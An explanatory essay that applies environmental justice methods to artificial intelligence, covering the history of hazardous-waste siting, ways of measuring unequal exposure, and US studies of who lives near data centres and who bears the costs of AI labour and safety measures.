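# How AI harms and safety burdens fall on communities with little power

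## Environmental justice and the burdens of AI

Environmental justice is a movement and a field of research concerned with who bears environmental harm, who decides about it, and whose knowledge counts. It grew out of disputes over waste dumps in the American South around 1980. It has since spread to many countries and causes, so the term has no universal definition, as the OECD's *A primer on environmental justice* notes. More recently, researchers have applied the approach to artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems need land, electricity, water and a great deal of human labour, and governments and companies use them to make decisions about people.

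Do the burdens of AI fall mainly on people with little say in the matter? And do safety rules focused on possible catastrophes neglect this inequality, or even make it worse?

### From Warren County to a field of research

In 1978 illegal dumpers left PCBs, a class of toxic industrial chemicals, along 241 miles of North Carolina roads, and the state needed a place for the contaminated soil. Officials considered more than 90 sites, according to *Siting of Hazardous Waste Landfills* (1983), a study for Congress by the General Accounting Office (GAO), a federal audit agency. They ended up with two that they rated as essentially equivalent, in Chatham County and Warren County. Chatham County refused to sell its site, and the state had no power to take it. The landfill went to a Warren County township where 66 percent of residents were Black, compared with 22 percent statewide. The state held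 a public hearing in January 1979, but it had already picked the site. Federal law required a hearing for other hazardous waste landfills but not for PCB landfills.

When the first truck arrived in September 1982, several hundred protesters met it. Police made 523 arrests over the next six weeks, according to the Exchange Project's *Warren County*. The protest did not stop the dumping, which EHN's *Pollution, Poverty, and People of Color* reports was complete by the end of October. But police had arrested Walter Fauntroy, a member of Congress, and he and a colleague then asked GAO for its study. In eight southeastern states, GAO found four landfills that took hazardous waste from elsewhere. Black residents were the majority around three of them, and at least 26 percent of people around all four lived below the poverty line. The study covered only those four sites, and GAO had agreed not to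 examine why officials chose them or whether they endangered anyone.

*Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States* (1987) provided national figures. It was published by the United Church of Christ Commission for Racial Justice, which had joined the Warren County protests. The report found that minority residents made up, on average, 12 percent of the population in communities without a commercial hazardous-waste facility, 24 percent in communities with one, and 38 percent in those with two or more or with one of the country's five largest landfills. Race was more closely associated with the location of these facilities than any other variable tested, including income. The report also found that more than half of the whole population lived in communities with closed or abandoned toxic sites, and that the share among Black and Hispanic Americans was only somewhat higher, at three in five.

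Robert Bullard, whom many call the father of environmental justice, had started earlier, in Houston, with a study for a lawsuit against a planned landfill. He and his students mapped the city's dumps by hand, and because Houston is flat, they checked any hill they noticed. Bullard recalls in One Breath Partnership's *The Mountains* that all five city-owned landfills and six of the eight city-owned incinerators were in Black neighbourhoods, although Black people made up about a quarter of the population. The residents still lost the lawsuit because they could not prove intent, he says in an interview on the history site Bunk.

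Researchers soon disputed how much of the pattern came from the choice of sites. In *Unpopular Neighbors*, Vicki Been (1994) used the census closest to each siting decision. All four of GAO's communities already had mostly Black populations when officials chose them, which strengthens the original finding. In Houston, only five of the ten sites she could trace were placed in areas with a clearly higher Black share than the city. The Black share around the landfills rose afterwards, perhaps because house prices fell and poorer people moved in. A later federal review, GAO's *Hazardous and Nonhazardous Waste*, did not find that minority or poor residents were over-represented near most ordinary municipal landfills. The early case is therefore much stronger for hazardous waste than for household rubbish.

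### Distribution, procedure and recognition

Counting dumps shows only who lives near them. In *Reconceiving Environmental Justice*, the political theorist David Schlosberg (2004) found that activists wanted more than distributive justice, which is fairness in who gets burdens and benefits. They also wanted procedural justice, which is fairness in who takes part in decisions, and recognition justice, which is fairness in whose identity and knowledge others respect. Rakova and Dobbe's *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems* (2023) applies these three categories to audits of algorithms, and each has a counterpart in AI.

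*Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) compares the water footprint of running AI workloads at nine data-centre campuses. The mean footprint ranged from 0.0475 millilitres at DayOne Nusajaya to 0.5360 at Huawei Horinger. Part of that elevenfold gap arises because the method gives water more weight where it is scarce, and the amounts are tiny. The burden is still uneven, because the water comes from one place while people anywhere can use the answers.

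One question of procedural justice is whether a person can find out that a government agency used AI in her case. In 2024 a US federal memorandum directed agencies to give people notice and a chance to opt out. Its April 2025 replacement dropped both requirements but kept appeal and human oversight, as Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) recount in *Between Niti and Nyaya*. The paper examines North Carolina, where a state framework directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but declares that it creates no enforceable right. Someone who never gets the notice therefore has no remedy under the framework. She can still appeal a refusal of benefits under older law, but she has little reason to raise the use of AI if she does not know about it.

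Failures of social recognition are harder to count. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) discusses speech recognition software that works badly for some people because of their race, location or gender identity. They may lose no money, but they have to change how they speak to use it. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, doubt that accuracy is enough when a system describes social groups, because members of a group disagree about what an accurate picture would be, and an accurate picture can still help keep a group in a subordinate position. They instead judge a portrayal by whether it reduces people's ability to take part in society as equals.

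Some philosophers deny that recognition needs to be treated separately from distribution. David Miller, following John Rawls, holds that a just distribution already presupposes equal respect. Schlosberg answers that this is true only in theory. In practice, he argues, people whom the authorities do not respect are shut out of decisions, and people who are shut out end up with the dump. "If you are not recognised, you do not participate," he writes. Warren County, where the hearing came after the decision, fits his account fairly well, though we cannot determine from a single case which failure came first.

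### Communities with little power

A community with little power is a group whose poverty, minority status, location or legal position gives it little influence over decisions that affect it. Its members need not live near one another. They may all depend on the same welfare programme or work for the same data-labelling contractor.

These sources of weakness often overlap, but the early cases show that a community can have one without another. Northwood Manor, the Houston neighbourhood in Bullard's lawsuit, was suburban and middle class, with single-family homes, and more than 82 percent of its residents were Black. A study of income alone would have missed it. In Sumter County, South Carolina, the area around one of GAO's four landfills was only 38 percent Black, but every resident below the poverty line was Black, so the overall percentage understated the Black share of the residents with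 the least influence. Chatham County's advantage over Warren County was its legal power to refuse to sell.

Legal status can also affect how much power people have, separately from income and race. In *Anatomy of Environmental Racism and the Environmental Justice Movement*, Bullard asks why some workers have protection from environmental threats while others, such as migrant farmworkers, "are still being poisoned". A migrant may earn a steady wage but have no vote. Language can also put people at a disadvantage, as when a phone system fails to recognize the speech of a prosperous person with an unfamiliar accent. It is safer to ask what influence a group has over a particular decision than to assume that one marker, such as income, predicts the others.

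### Infrastructure, labour and decisions

Bullard always saw the environment as more than air and water. "The environment is everything: where we live, work, play, go to school," he said in an interview that Bergmann and Solomun quote in *From Tech to Justice*. Their essay criticises research on "green AI" for measuring energy use in the abstract and overlooking the places and workers that AI depends on. Under this broad definition of the environment, AI burdens reach people by three routes.

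AI infrastructure consists mainly of data centres, which are buildings or groups of buildings full of computers that store data and run programs for users elsewhere. AI companies use them to train models and answer users' requests. Hyperscale data centres are very large sites that serve a single technology company, while co-location data centres are smaller buildings whose owners rent space to many customers. Both kinds bring a locality tax revenue and some jobs, but they also increase demand for its electricity and water. Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed members of North Carolina's AI council, one of whom recalled that people feared data centres because they did not want their energy costs to rise. Disclosure rules may help less than one would expect, because a state can learn exactly what a centre consumes without giving its neighbours anywhere to complain.

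The burden of AI labour falls on different people, often in other countries. Data workers are paid to label, rate, write or screen the material that developers use to train and check AI systems, and some of that material is disturbing. *You Can't Get There From Here* (2025) cites research on low-paid workers behind AI who suffer anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress from what they have to view, many of whom stay because they have no other job option.

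*Algorithmic Pollution* (Marjanovic, Cecez-Kecmanovic and Vidgen, 2021) describes how public bodies use automated systems to predict which children are at risk, determine who may receive welfare payments, rank applicants for housing and direct police. The people who depend on these services are often among the most vulnerable in society. Wealthier people seldom apply, so even a system with the same error rate for everyone would make most of its errors on vulnerable people. Private employers use such systems too. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, argues in the collection *Our Tech, Our Future* that automated hiring tools learn from past records and can repeat the discrimination in them, harming women, older workers, people of colour, religious workers and people with disabilities.

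### Safety burdens

The Warren County landfill was itself a safety measure. The state built it to hold poisoned soil removed from 241 miles of roadside. People along those roads were presumably better off, but one township had to take the soil. One can think the clean-up was right and still ask why the burden fell there.

AI safety imposes burdens of the same kind. A safety burden is a harm or loss that someone bears so that an AI system becomes or stays safe. Data workers bear one when they read accounts of child abuse so that a filter can learn to block such material. Other people bear one when the filter blocks their harmless messages by mistake (a false positive), or when they lose access to a useful service because its developer judged it too risky to offer.

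A harm that safety work fails to prevent is different from a burden that safety work imposes. If a hiring tool rejects a qualified applicant because of her disability, she is harmed by a lack of protection. The difference affects the remedy. More testing might have spared her, whereas more filtering, by the usual methods, may need more data workers to read abuse and may block more harmless messages. In practice the distinction can be hard to draw, because the same worker may label street scenes to make a product useful and screen violent images to make it safe on the same day.

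Which harms count as safety problems depends partly on which systems and dangers lawmakers have in mind. Much recent regulation concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, which laws usually identify by the amount of computing power used to train them. This regulation focuses on catastrophic risk, the risk of very large-scale harm such as mass deaths from a weapon or the loss of human control over an AI system. Legal definitions differ on how large the harm must be, but a wrongly refused benefit falls below every threshold, however many people it happens to, unless the law adds such cases together.

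### Where the comparison with pollution is weak

The word "pollution" applies almost literally to data centres, and because they have addresses, a researcher can map them and see who lives nearby. The harm from automated decisions is harder to locate. Marjanovic and colleagues want to call it "algorithmic pollution" and insist that the term is not a metaphor, since people spoke of social and moral pollution long before they spoke of the environmental kind. The name may well draw attention to the harm, but it does not help anyone find it.

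One difficulty is that many AI harms have no location. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, borrow the distinction between ambient exposure, which comes from surroundings that people share, and personal exposure, which for AI means a person's own use of it. They describe ambient exposure to AI as "non-local" because one update to a model can change what happens to millions of people, wherever they live. People who avoid AI are still exposed, since an insurer or a hospital may apply it to them. In a survey of 1,163 US adults that the paper uses, 73 percent of those without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, against 41 percent of those with at least a bachelor's degree. The paper also cautions that AI can help as well as harm, so less exposure is not always better. A community can have reason to complain that a useful medical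 tool never reached it, just as it can about a dump that is too close.

People may also never learn that they were harmed. Pollution can be invisible too, and the Commission for Racial Justice wrote of "unknowing victims" in 1987. But an outsider can test a well or notice a landfill in Houston, whereas a rejected job applicant sees only the rejection. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, calls this the knowledge gap problem and pairs it with a threshold problem, in which each person's loss is too small to justify the cost of a challenge. According to *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of US federal opinions, harms from algorithmic discrimination are also often so diffuse and individual that they complicate class certification, the step at which a judge allows many people to sue as one group.

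Environmental law faced a similar problem earlier, since damage to a river or the air may not cause any one person a provable injury. Smuha proposes that European lawmakers adopt its approach for AI. Public bodies would monitor AI's effects and publish their findings, and people would have rights to information, to a hearing in court and to take part in public decisions without having to show that a system had harmed them personally.

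## How to measure whether a burden falls unequally

The kind of monitoring Smuha proposes would have to distinguish an unequal burden from an equal one. Environmental researchers have worked on this problem since at least the early 1970s, and the answer often depends on the method. For the same waste sites and census, one counting method shows almost no racial gap, while another shows a gap of about 20 percentage points.

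### From counting sites to measuring distance

The oldest method, known as unit-hazard coincidence, uses existing geographic areas, usually zip codes or census tracts (US statistical areas of about 4,000 people). The researcher notes which areas contain a facility and compares their residents with those of all the other areas. The Commission for Racial Justice used this method in 1987. The method is appealing because it requires only a list of addresses and a census.

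Mohai and Saha (2007), in *Racial Inequality in the Distribution of Hazardous Waste*, explain why comparing census tracts that contain a facility with tracts that don't can mislead. Among US commercial hazardous-waste facilities, 49 percent were within a quarter of a mile of their tract's boundary. People just across the line live close to the waste, but this method puts them in the comparison group. Tracts also vary widely in size. The smallest with a facility covered less than a tenth of a square mile and the largest more than 7,500 square miles, so some "host" residents lived many miles from the site.

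Mohai and Saha instead drew circles around 608 facilities. Some tracts lay only partly inside a circle, so they needed a rule for counting those tracts' residents. One rule, areal apportionment, counts residents in proportion to the share of the tract's area inside the circle. If a quarter of a 4,000-person tract is inside, it counts 1,000 residents, which assumes that people live evenly across the tract. A cruder rule counts all of a tract's residents if at least half of its area is inside.

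The racial gap was much larger when Mohai and Saha measured distance from a facility instead of comparing whole tracts. In the tract comparison, people of colour made up 25.4 percent of residents in tracts with a facility and 24.2 percent elsewhere. Within one mile of a facility, their share was 46.2 percent under the half-area rule and 43.2 percent under apportionment, against 24 percent farther away. The gap in poverty rates grew from half a percentage point to 7.6 points under the half-area rule. The method also affected the apparent cause. When the analysis included income, education and occupation, the Black and Hispanic shares of the population still predicted where facilities were in the distance comparison, but not in the tract comparison.

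Distance is still only a stand-in for harm. A well-run site may release little pollution, and wind can carry smoke well beyond a one-mile circle. Mohai and Saha accept this but point out that neighbours also face noise, smells, traffic and lower house prices.

### Modelling exposure

Exposure is the amount of a hazard that actually reaches a person. Researchers can rarely measure it person by person, so they estimate it. They start with an inventory of emissions, use a computer model of the atmosphere to calculate the concentration of a pollutant in each small area, and combine the result with census data on who lives there. A group's population-weighted mean exposure is then

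E = (n₁c₁ + n₂c₂ + … + nₖcₖ) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

where n₁ is the number of group members in area 1, c₁ is the concentration there, and so on for all k areas. If 900 members of a group live where the concentration is 10 and 100 live where it is 5, their mean exposure is 9.5. A simple average of the two areas would give 7.5 and understate what most of them breathe.

*PM2.5 air pollution inequities in the US by sector and state* (Bekbulat, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares a group's exposure to fine particles, a major cause of early death, with the average for everyone in its state. It reports the absolute gap, which is the difference in mean exposure, and the relative gap, which is that difference as a percentage of the state average. For industrial emissions in the median state, the absolute gap for Black residents fell from 0.14 micrograms per cubic metre in 2002 to 0.11 in 2019, while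 the relative gap stayed at about 12 percent. The relative gap for low-income residents was about half a percent.

The smaller absolute gap is a real improvement, because differences in health risk follow it. But the stable relative gap suggests that cleaner air did little to change who lives in the most polluted places. The estimates are also quite uncertain, since inventories of directly emitted particles can be wrong by a factor of two or more.

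The measured inequality also depends on the pollutant chosen. *A hyperlocal hybrid data fusion near-road PM2.5 and NO2 annual risk* estimates that people of colour in the United States are exposed to 11 percent more fine-particle pollution than white people, and 39 percent more nitrogen dioxide. A review, *Satellite data for environmental justice*, reports the same general pattern. A study of fine particles alone would understate the inequality in air pollution.

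One can also ask who causes the pollution. Tessum, Apte and colleagues (2019), in *Inequity in consumption of goods and services adds to racial–ethnic disparities*, traced US fine-particle emissions through the economy to the people whose purchases ultimately led to them. They defined a group's pollution inequity as

I = E ÷ C − 1

where E is the pollution that the group breathes and C is the pollution that its consumption causes for everyone, adjusted for the size of the group. A positive value means that the group breathes more than it causes. In 2015 Black Americans breathed 6.0 micrograms per cubic metre and caused 3.8, which gives an inequity of 56 percent before rounding. For Hispanic Americans the figures were 5.5 and 3.4, an inequity of 63 percent. Everyone else, mostly white, breathed 4.6 and caused 5.5, an advantage of 17 percent.

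This measure accounts for who causes the pollution, but it can change for reasons unrelated to air quality. Differences in consumption account for 52 percent of the inequity for Black Americans and 73 percent for Hispanic Americans. If a poor group becomes richer and buys more, its measured inequity falls even if its exposure to pollution stays the same. The ratio is best read alongside the exposure figures, which roughly halved for all three groups between 2003 and 2015.

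### What a control for location reveals and hides

Researchers have to choose a comparison group, however well they measure exposure. Suppose an invented country has 1,000 census tracts, some of which host a facility.

| | Majority-Black tracts with a facility | Majority-white tracts with a facility | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 8 of 90 | 32 of 400 | about 1.1 |
| Countryside | 0 of 10 | 4 of 500 | 0 |
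| Whole country | 8 of 100 | 36 of 900 | about 2.1 |

The odds for a group of tracts are the number with a facility divided by the number without one. An odds ratio divides the odds for one group by the odds for another, so 1 means no difference:

Whole country: (8 ÷ 92) ÷ (36 ÷ 864) ≈ 2.1

Cities only: (8 ÷ 82) ÷ (32 ÷ 368) ≈ 1.1

Most of the national gap disappears within cities because 40 of the 44 facilities are urban, as are 90 percent of the majority-Black tracts but only 44 percent of the majority-white ones. (The numbers are also small. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the national figure runs from about 0.9 to 4.6, so even the 2.1 could be chance.)

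If companies had favoured Black neighbourhoods over white ones in the same cities, the urban odds ratio, which controls for location, should be well above 1, but it is not. A rule against racial bias in choosing among urban sites would therefore do little here. Still, majority-Black tracts are twice as likely to have a facility, and attributing this to urban geography does not reduce the burden on their residents.

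Controlling for industrial land can also hide discrimination when segregation helped determine where that land is and who lives near it. *Which came first, people or pollution?* (Mohai and Saha, 2015) describes how US cities once placed industrial zones in communities of colour, while lenders refused mortgages to minority buyers in white areas and estate agents steered them elsewhere. A company today may choose industrial land without considering race and still end up next to a Black neighbourhood. A researcher who compares only industrial tracts may then find no racial gap. That finding would fairly describe the company's decision, but it would leave out the earlier decisions that put the people and the industrial zone side by side.

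Some influential research in the 1990s compared census tracts only within metropolitan areas that already had a hazardous-waste facility. Mohai and Saha suggest that this choice may partly explain why the research found smaller gaps. Researchers who study where data centres are built face the same choice. They should report the results with and without this restriction, and say what they think caused any difference.

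### Which came first

A map of today's population cannot show whether a neighbourhood was poor before a facility arrived or became poor afterwards. Been's *Locally Undesirable Land Uses in Minority Neighborhoods* explains how the second, which lawyers call "coming to the nuisance", could happen. Between 17 and 20 percent of US households moved each year in the 1970s and 1980s. A dump may lower nearby house prices and prompt residents who can afford it to leave. Poorer people then move in because the housing is cheap, and discrimination elsewhere may leave Black families with few other options.

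The right remedy depends on what causes the unequal burden. If officials choose sites unfairly, better rules for choosing them could help. But if the housing market produces the pattern, even a fair distribution of sites would become unequal over time.

Been's evidence was mixed. The later rise in the Black share of the population near Houston's landfills fits the market explanation, but around the four landfills in GAO's study, the Black share fell after every siting, and in two of the communities it fell by about a third. Been acknowledged that both samples were tiny. Two national studies later in the 1990s found little evidence for either explanation, but they compared whole census tracts and so have the problems of that method.

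In a companion to their 2015 review, Mohai and Saha (2015) repeated the test using distances. They examined who lived within three kilometres of 319 hazardous-waste facilities that opened between 1966 and 1995, using the census nearest to each opening. In every period, people of colour were already over-represented near the facilities around the time they opened. Their share often kept growing afterwards, but for facilities that opened after 1975, the growth had usually begun at least a decade before the opening. Mohai and Saha conclude that changing neighbourhoods attract facilities, perhaps because residents who are new to each other find it harder to organise opposition. Most of the pattern disappeared when they tested whole census tracts instead.

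Their detailed results are less uniform than this conclusion suggests. After they controlled for property values, education and occupation, a higher Black share predicted new facilities only between 1976 and 1985. The Hispanic share was a more consistent predictor, but not for facilities that opened in 1971–1975 or after 1990.

The housing-market explanation is also hard to test, because a falling white share could mean that white residents left, that other people arrived, or that everyone was leaving at different speeds. Mohai and Saha checked the population counts and found that white residents were leaving while Hispanic and Asian residents arrived, with little net movement of Black residents. But a census does not follow individual households or record why they moved. *Meeting Urban Housing Needs* argues that the usual models cannot identify how individuals respond to pollution, which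 would explain why studies of moves after siting disagree. The evidence for unequal siting of hazardous-waste facilities is fairly good, but the role of later moves remains uncertain.

### Screening indices

Governments that want to direct money or inspections to overburdened places need to rank them. Screening indices do this by combining pollution with vulnerability, which is how badly a given exposure hurts people because of their health, income or lack of means to respond.

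CalEnviroScreen, which California's environmental agency publishes, is the best-known example. Version 4.0, from 2021, uses 21 indicators, and the agency gives each census tract a percentile rank on every one. To calculate a pollution score, it averages the ranks for exposures, such as diesel exhaust, and separately for environmental effects, such as nearby clean-up sites, then gives the second average half the weight of the first. For a population score, it weights health, such as asthma rates, and social conditions, such as poverty and unemployment, equally. The agency scales both scores to a maximum of 10 and multiplies them.

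A tract with a pollution score of 8 and a population score of 9 gets 72, while an equally polluted tract with a population score of 3 gets 24. Multiplying the scores reflects the idea that pollution does more harm to vulnerable people, but it also means a polluted, prosperous tract may get little help. California treats tracts in the top quarter as disadvantaged, which gives them priority for some climate funds.

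These technical choices, which few residents will ever hear about, can determine whether a tract near the cut-off gets funding. Huynh, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating allocative tradeoffs and harms in an environmental justice data tool*, rebuilt the index and varied its design in plausible ways, such as by changing the health indicators or the way of combining the scores. About 16 percent of tracts could gain or lose their designation as a result. They estimated that the designation roughly doubled a tract's funding, an effect worth about $2 billion over four years. The index also measures asthma by emergency room visits, so a community whose members avoid hospitals will look healthier than it is.

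California's CalEnviroScreen index could not include race as a factor, and the state published a separate analysis of how the scores relate to race (Gore-Mann, Le and Ayyagari, 2023, *Making Participation in Algorithm-Assisted Decisionmaking in Climate Investments More Accessible and Equitable*). The paper also shows how an index can be used to expose a bad policy. A California agency commissioned a tool to choose priority areas for broadband funding, and the tool favoured places where investment would be profitable. The chosen areas had average CalEnviroScreen scores between 19 and 28, while the average for Black and Latino communities was above 65. After a public outcry, the agency dropped the priority areas.

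Showing that an index sends help to the right people is harder. *Equitably allocating wildfire resilience investments for power grids* (2024) proposes a sensible test for the Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool, which the Biden administration used to direct federal investment. The test simulates spending on buried power lines under the tool's priorities and calculates how much electricity different groups would still lose. This is a better way to evaluate the tool than counting the poor tracts on its list.

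The federal tools have since lost their official backing. EJScreen, the Environmental Protection Agency's public mapping tool, combined pollution data with the shares of low-income residents and people of colour. The agency took it offline in February 2025, shortly after the White House removed the Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool. Public Environmental Data Partners, a coalition of researchers and non-profit groups, put unofficial copies of both online. The copies keep the old data available, but no federal agency has to update or use them. Bekbulat and colleagues see limited prospects for national environmental justice policy under the present administration and expect the states to matter more.

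### Applying the method to AI

To describe the burdens of AI in the same way, researchers need to identify the hazard, the people it could reach, how much of it reaches them, how badly it hurts them, and who benefits.

| | Data centre | Labelling task | Scoring algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Generator exhaust, noise, demand for water and power | Disturbing text, images or video | Wrong decisions |
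| Exposed population | Neighbours, and customers of the same utilities | Workers who receive the material | Everyone whom the system scores |
| Exposure | Pollution at home, water lost, dollars added to bills | Hours of viewing, weighted by severity | Number of decisions and chance of error |
| Vulnerability | Asthma, low income, no other water source | Past trauma, no counselling, no other job | No savings, no means to appeal |
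| Benefit | Taxes, jobs, services for distant users | Wages, and safer products for users | Correct decisions, faster service, lower costs |

Data centres are the easiest case to measure, because a researcher can model the exhaust from their generators like any other smoke. Electricity costs need a different map, because they follow the utility's service area. A household 50 miles from a data centre may pay more for power, while one next door to it may pay nothing extra if it buys from another utility.

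For labelling, the population-weighted mean could become the average number of hours that members of a group spend on disturbing material. But there is no census of data workers, and their employers hold the best records of who viewed what. Tessum and colleagues' comparison would also be useful, since the people who post or request the material are seldom the ones who have to look at it.

The choice of comparison group also matters for scoring algorithms. Suppose a fraud detector wrongly flags 10 percent of honest benefit claimants from every group. Among claimants, the odds ratio is 1. But if 30 percent of a poorer group and 10 percent of a richer group claim benefits, all honestly, the detector wrongly flags 3 percent of the poorer group and 1 percent of the richer one. Across the whole population, the odds ratio is about 3.1. An audit of claimants can therefore correctly find equal treatment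 even though the errors fall more heavily on the poorer group. That group also receives benefits at a higher rate, so a fair assessment has to count those too.

Equal error rates are also not enough because each group's relative access can depend on how accurate the system is and how many places are available. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026) argues that auditors of public-sector algorithms should also check how strongly access depends on these two factors. Suppose the scores of two groups follow the same bell curve, except that one group's average is half a standard deviation lower. If the cut-off admits 20 percent of the higher-scoring group, it admits 9 percent of the other, a ratio of 2.2. If places are so scarce that only 1 percent of the higher-scoring group gets in, the ratio is more than 4, even though the algorithm is the same.

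### An environmental-justice audit

Numbers of this kind measure distribution much better than procedure or recognition. Rakova and Dobbe's *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems* proposes a wider audit, made up mainly of questions. The audit has no prescribed order but amounts to roughly five steps.

1. Auditors draw the boundary of the system widely enough to include its mines, data centres and electronic waste, as well as the institutions that use it.
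2. They work through a grid of questions. One side covers the links between people and nature, nature and technology, and people and technology. The other covers everyday needs, community and identity, and relations with other living things. An auditor might ask whether the system affects access to water, or whose knowledge counts as data.
3. They gather evidence from affected people as well as specialists, and publish disagreements and alternatives along with any recommendation. Rakova and Dobbe's model is a British exercise in which citizens and specialists compared options for radioactive waste.
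4. They check that people can report harm, contest decisions and obtain a remedy.
5. They judge the effects in the particular places where the system operates, ideally with tools that local people have developed.

The second step could catch problems an odds ratio would miss, such as a welfare system whose designers never spoke to a claimant. But the grid has no scale or threshold, so two auditors could give the same system very different verdicts, and a company could answer every question without changing anything. Rakova and Dobbe do not try the audit on a real system and leave its use in particular fields to future work. They also warn of "participation washing", in which a developer consults people mainly to make a project look legitimate.

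Auditors' lack of power is another obstacle. Rakova and Dobbe cite a survey of 189 people who do algorithmic audits or closely related work. The respondents' biggest difficulties were a lack of support for doing an audit at all and a lack of means to enforce the results. Better questions will not solve either problem unless someone can require companies to answer them.

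## Where data centres are built and who lives near them

In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers tested whether data centres follow the same pattern as the waste sites, and their main findings conflict. One study reports that majority-Black neighbourhoods have more than twice the odds of hosting a data centre. Another, with a similar number of sites, reports no systematic tendency towards poorer or less white places. Much of the conflict arises because the researchers counted different data centres.

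### How developers choose a site

Developers usually look for electricity first, because a large AI site may need hundreds of megawatts and its owner wants them quickly. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) describes power supply and grid capacity as the main constraint. Fibre-optic connections are nearly as important. Developers also weigh flood and earthquake risk, water, tax relief, permits and the price of land. They often choose a site with better access to power over one with better access to water.

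The location of a data centre depends partly on how close it must be to its customers. Rice Business' *Data center location decisions focus on cost and proximity, not job centers* summarises a study of US data centres in 2018 and 2019 by Tommy Pan Fang and Shane Greenstein. Hospitals and trading firms cannot tolerate delays, so the owners of co-location centres pay for expensive land near them. Every metropolitan area with more than 700,000 residents had at least one co-location centre. Cloud companies can serve customers from far away, and they build very large data centres in thinly populated places where electricity, land and construction are cheap.

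None of these criteria includes race, but older segregation can affect most of them. In the United States, redlining, the practice of denying people of colour loans and other opportunities, kept them in particular neighbourhoods. *Black Neighborhoods Are Twice as Likely To House a Data Center* (Gault, 2026) reports that power companies often ran transmission lines through majority-Black neighbourhoods. A developer who wants to be near a line may therefore build in one of these neighbourhoods. Fibre networks and business customers draw co-location centres into cities, which tend to be more racially diverse than the countryside.

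Closed power plants also attract data centres, because their grid connections remain. NYU Tandon's *Inside the Urban Machine*, a summary of a 2026 study in the journal *Nature Cities*, reports that data centres under development are twice as likely to be in cities that overlap with federal "energy communities". The government created that category to steer investment to regions hurt by coal plant closures. People who lived beside a coal plant may therefore get a data centre next. Many of them are white, so data centres that replace coal plants are not always in communities of colour.

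Past decisions about land and zoning can affect where data centres are built decades later. In Taylor, Texas, a white family gave the city land next to a Black neighbourhood for a park. The city never built the park, and a data centre is now planned for the site, Gault reports. The AI Now Institute's *Zoning & Land Use* recommends that local governments allow data centres only in areas zoned for heavy industry. That would keep them away from many homes, but US cities once placed industrial zones in communities of colour, as Mohai and Saha describe, so the rule could steer data centres to the same neighbourhoods. Residents could also lose the chance of a hearing, because a developer often needs no rezoning where data centres are already allowed.

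Most state and local policies on data centres encourage them with tax breaks and subsidies, according to a 2025 report that USC Dornsife summarises. Pan Fang and Greenstein's study suggests that these incentives matter less to cloud companies than power, network connections and construction costs. The prospect of tax revenue may matter more to local officials. GPB News' *The promise of quintupled tax revenue* (2026) reports that city leaders in Forsyth, Georgia, approved a hyperscale site on timberland against their planning board's advice. A place with a small tax base has more reason to accept such an offer, so poverty could attract data centres even if developers paid no attention to it.

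Residents can often intervene only when a project needs local approval, and by then they may still know little about it. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Why are communities pushing back against data centers?* (2026), the researcher Ben Green describes secret contracts, heavy redactions and policymakers who sign nondisclosure agreements. DeSmog's *How Data Center Developers Staked Their Claim in Rural Georgia* (2026) reports that the property company Prologis hid its role in a proposed campus in Coweta County, Georgia, for months while a small local firm represented the project in public. Residents therefore spent part of the debate not knowing whose project it was. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Coweta votes to turn this 800-acre forest into $17B data center campus* (2026) reports that county commissioners approved the rezoning by three votes to two after 15 months of debate.

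### The racial gap

The largest racial gap appears in the Multiracial Democracy Project's *Redlining in the Age of AI* (2026), a study by researchers at George Washington University and American University. They combined the locations of 5,291 data centres with data on about 81,000 census tracts. Compared with a white tract in the same state, the odds of hosting a data centre were 2.2 times as high for a majority-Black tract, 2.6 times as high for a majority-Hispanic tract and 4.2 times as high for a majority-Asian tract. The gaps remained after the researchers controlled for population, household income, education, land costs and distance from major transmission lines.

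These controls show that the gap does not arise only because Black neighbourhoods are poorer or closer to power lines, or because a few states have both many data centres and many Black residents. But Gault does not list population density or whether a tract is urban among the controls. A tract's population is a poor substitute, because the Census Bureau draws tracts to hold roughly similar numbers of people. Land costs probably capture some of the difference between city and countryside, but the study may still partly be comparing Black city neighbourhoods with white farmland, as in the invented country described earlier.

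The controls could also make the gap look too small, because controlling for transmission lines removes any effect that segregation had on where companies built those lines.

The ratio for majority-Asian tracts shows a strong racial pattern, but it does not necessarily mean that the neighbours have little power. Asian American households have higher average incomes than white ones, and NYU Tandon counts 130 data centres in the San Jose area, which has many prosperous Asian residents.

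Data centres are rare. Only 728 of about 85,000 US tracts gained one between 2010 and 2023, according to another study. Even with doubled odds, nearly all majority-Black tracts have none.

A study that used distance instead of tract boundaries also found a racial gap. *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* (Hampton and Nost, 2025), published on the website of the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a research network, examined the areas within one mile of 550 data centres, where about 4 million people live. These residents are disproportionately people of colour compared with the national median, but usually not disproportionately poor.

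The 550 sites are just under a tenth of the US total, and all appear in Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) records, so they may not be typical. Hampton and Nost also found that air pollution near the sites was above the national median, especially for people of colour. But their figures cover pollution from every source, so they do not show how much came from the data centres.

News reports have overstated this study. Capital B, a news organisation that covers Black communities, reported that the communities closest to data centres are "overwhelmingly" non-white. Hampton and Nost use that word more narrowly, to describe the most polluted neighbourhoods within the one-mile areas.

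Some other evidence is weaker than it sounds. *More Than Half of Washington State's Data Centers* (Inside Climate News) reports on a study of 81 data centres in the state by the non-profit group Front and Centered. More than half were in tracts with the highest proportions of people of colour, which fits the national studies. Nearly half were in tracts that scored 7 or above on the state's scale of environmental health burdens, but each of the scale's ten scores covers a tenth of tracts, so an even spread would put 40 percent of the sites there. Similarly, half of all tracts are above the national median for social vulnerability by definition. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) cites a national study that found nearly half of all sites in those tracts as evidence of a very strong link, though an even spread would produce about the same result.

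### Planned sites are different

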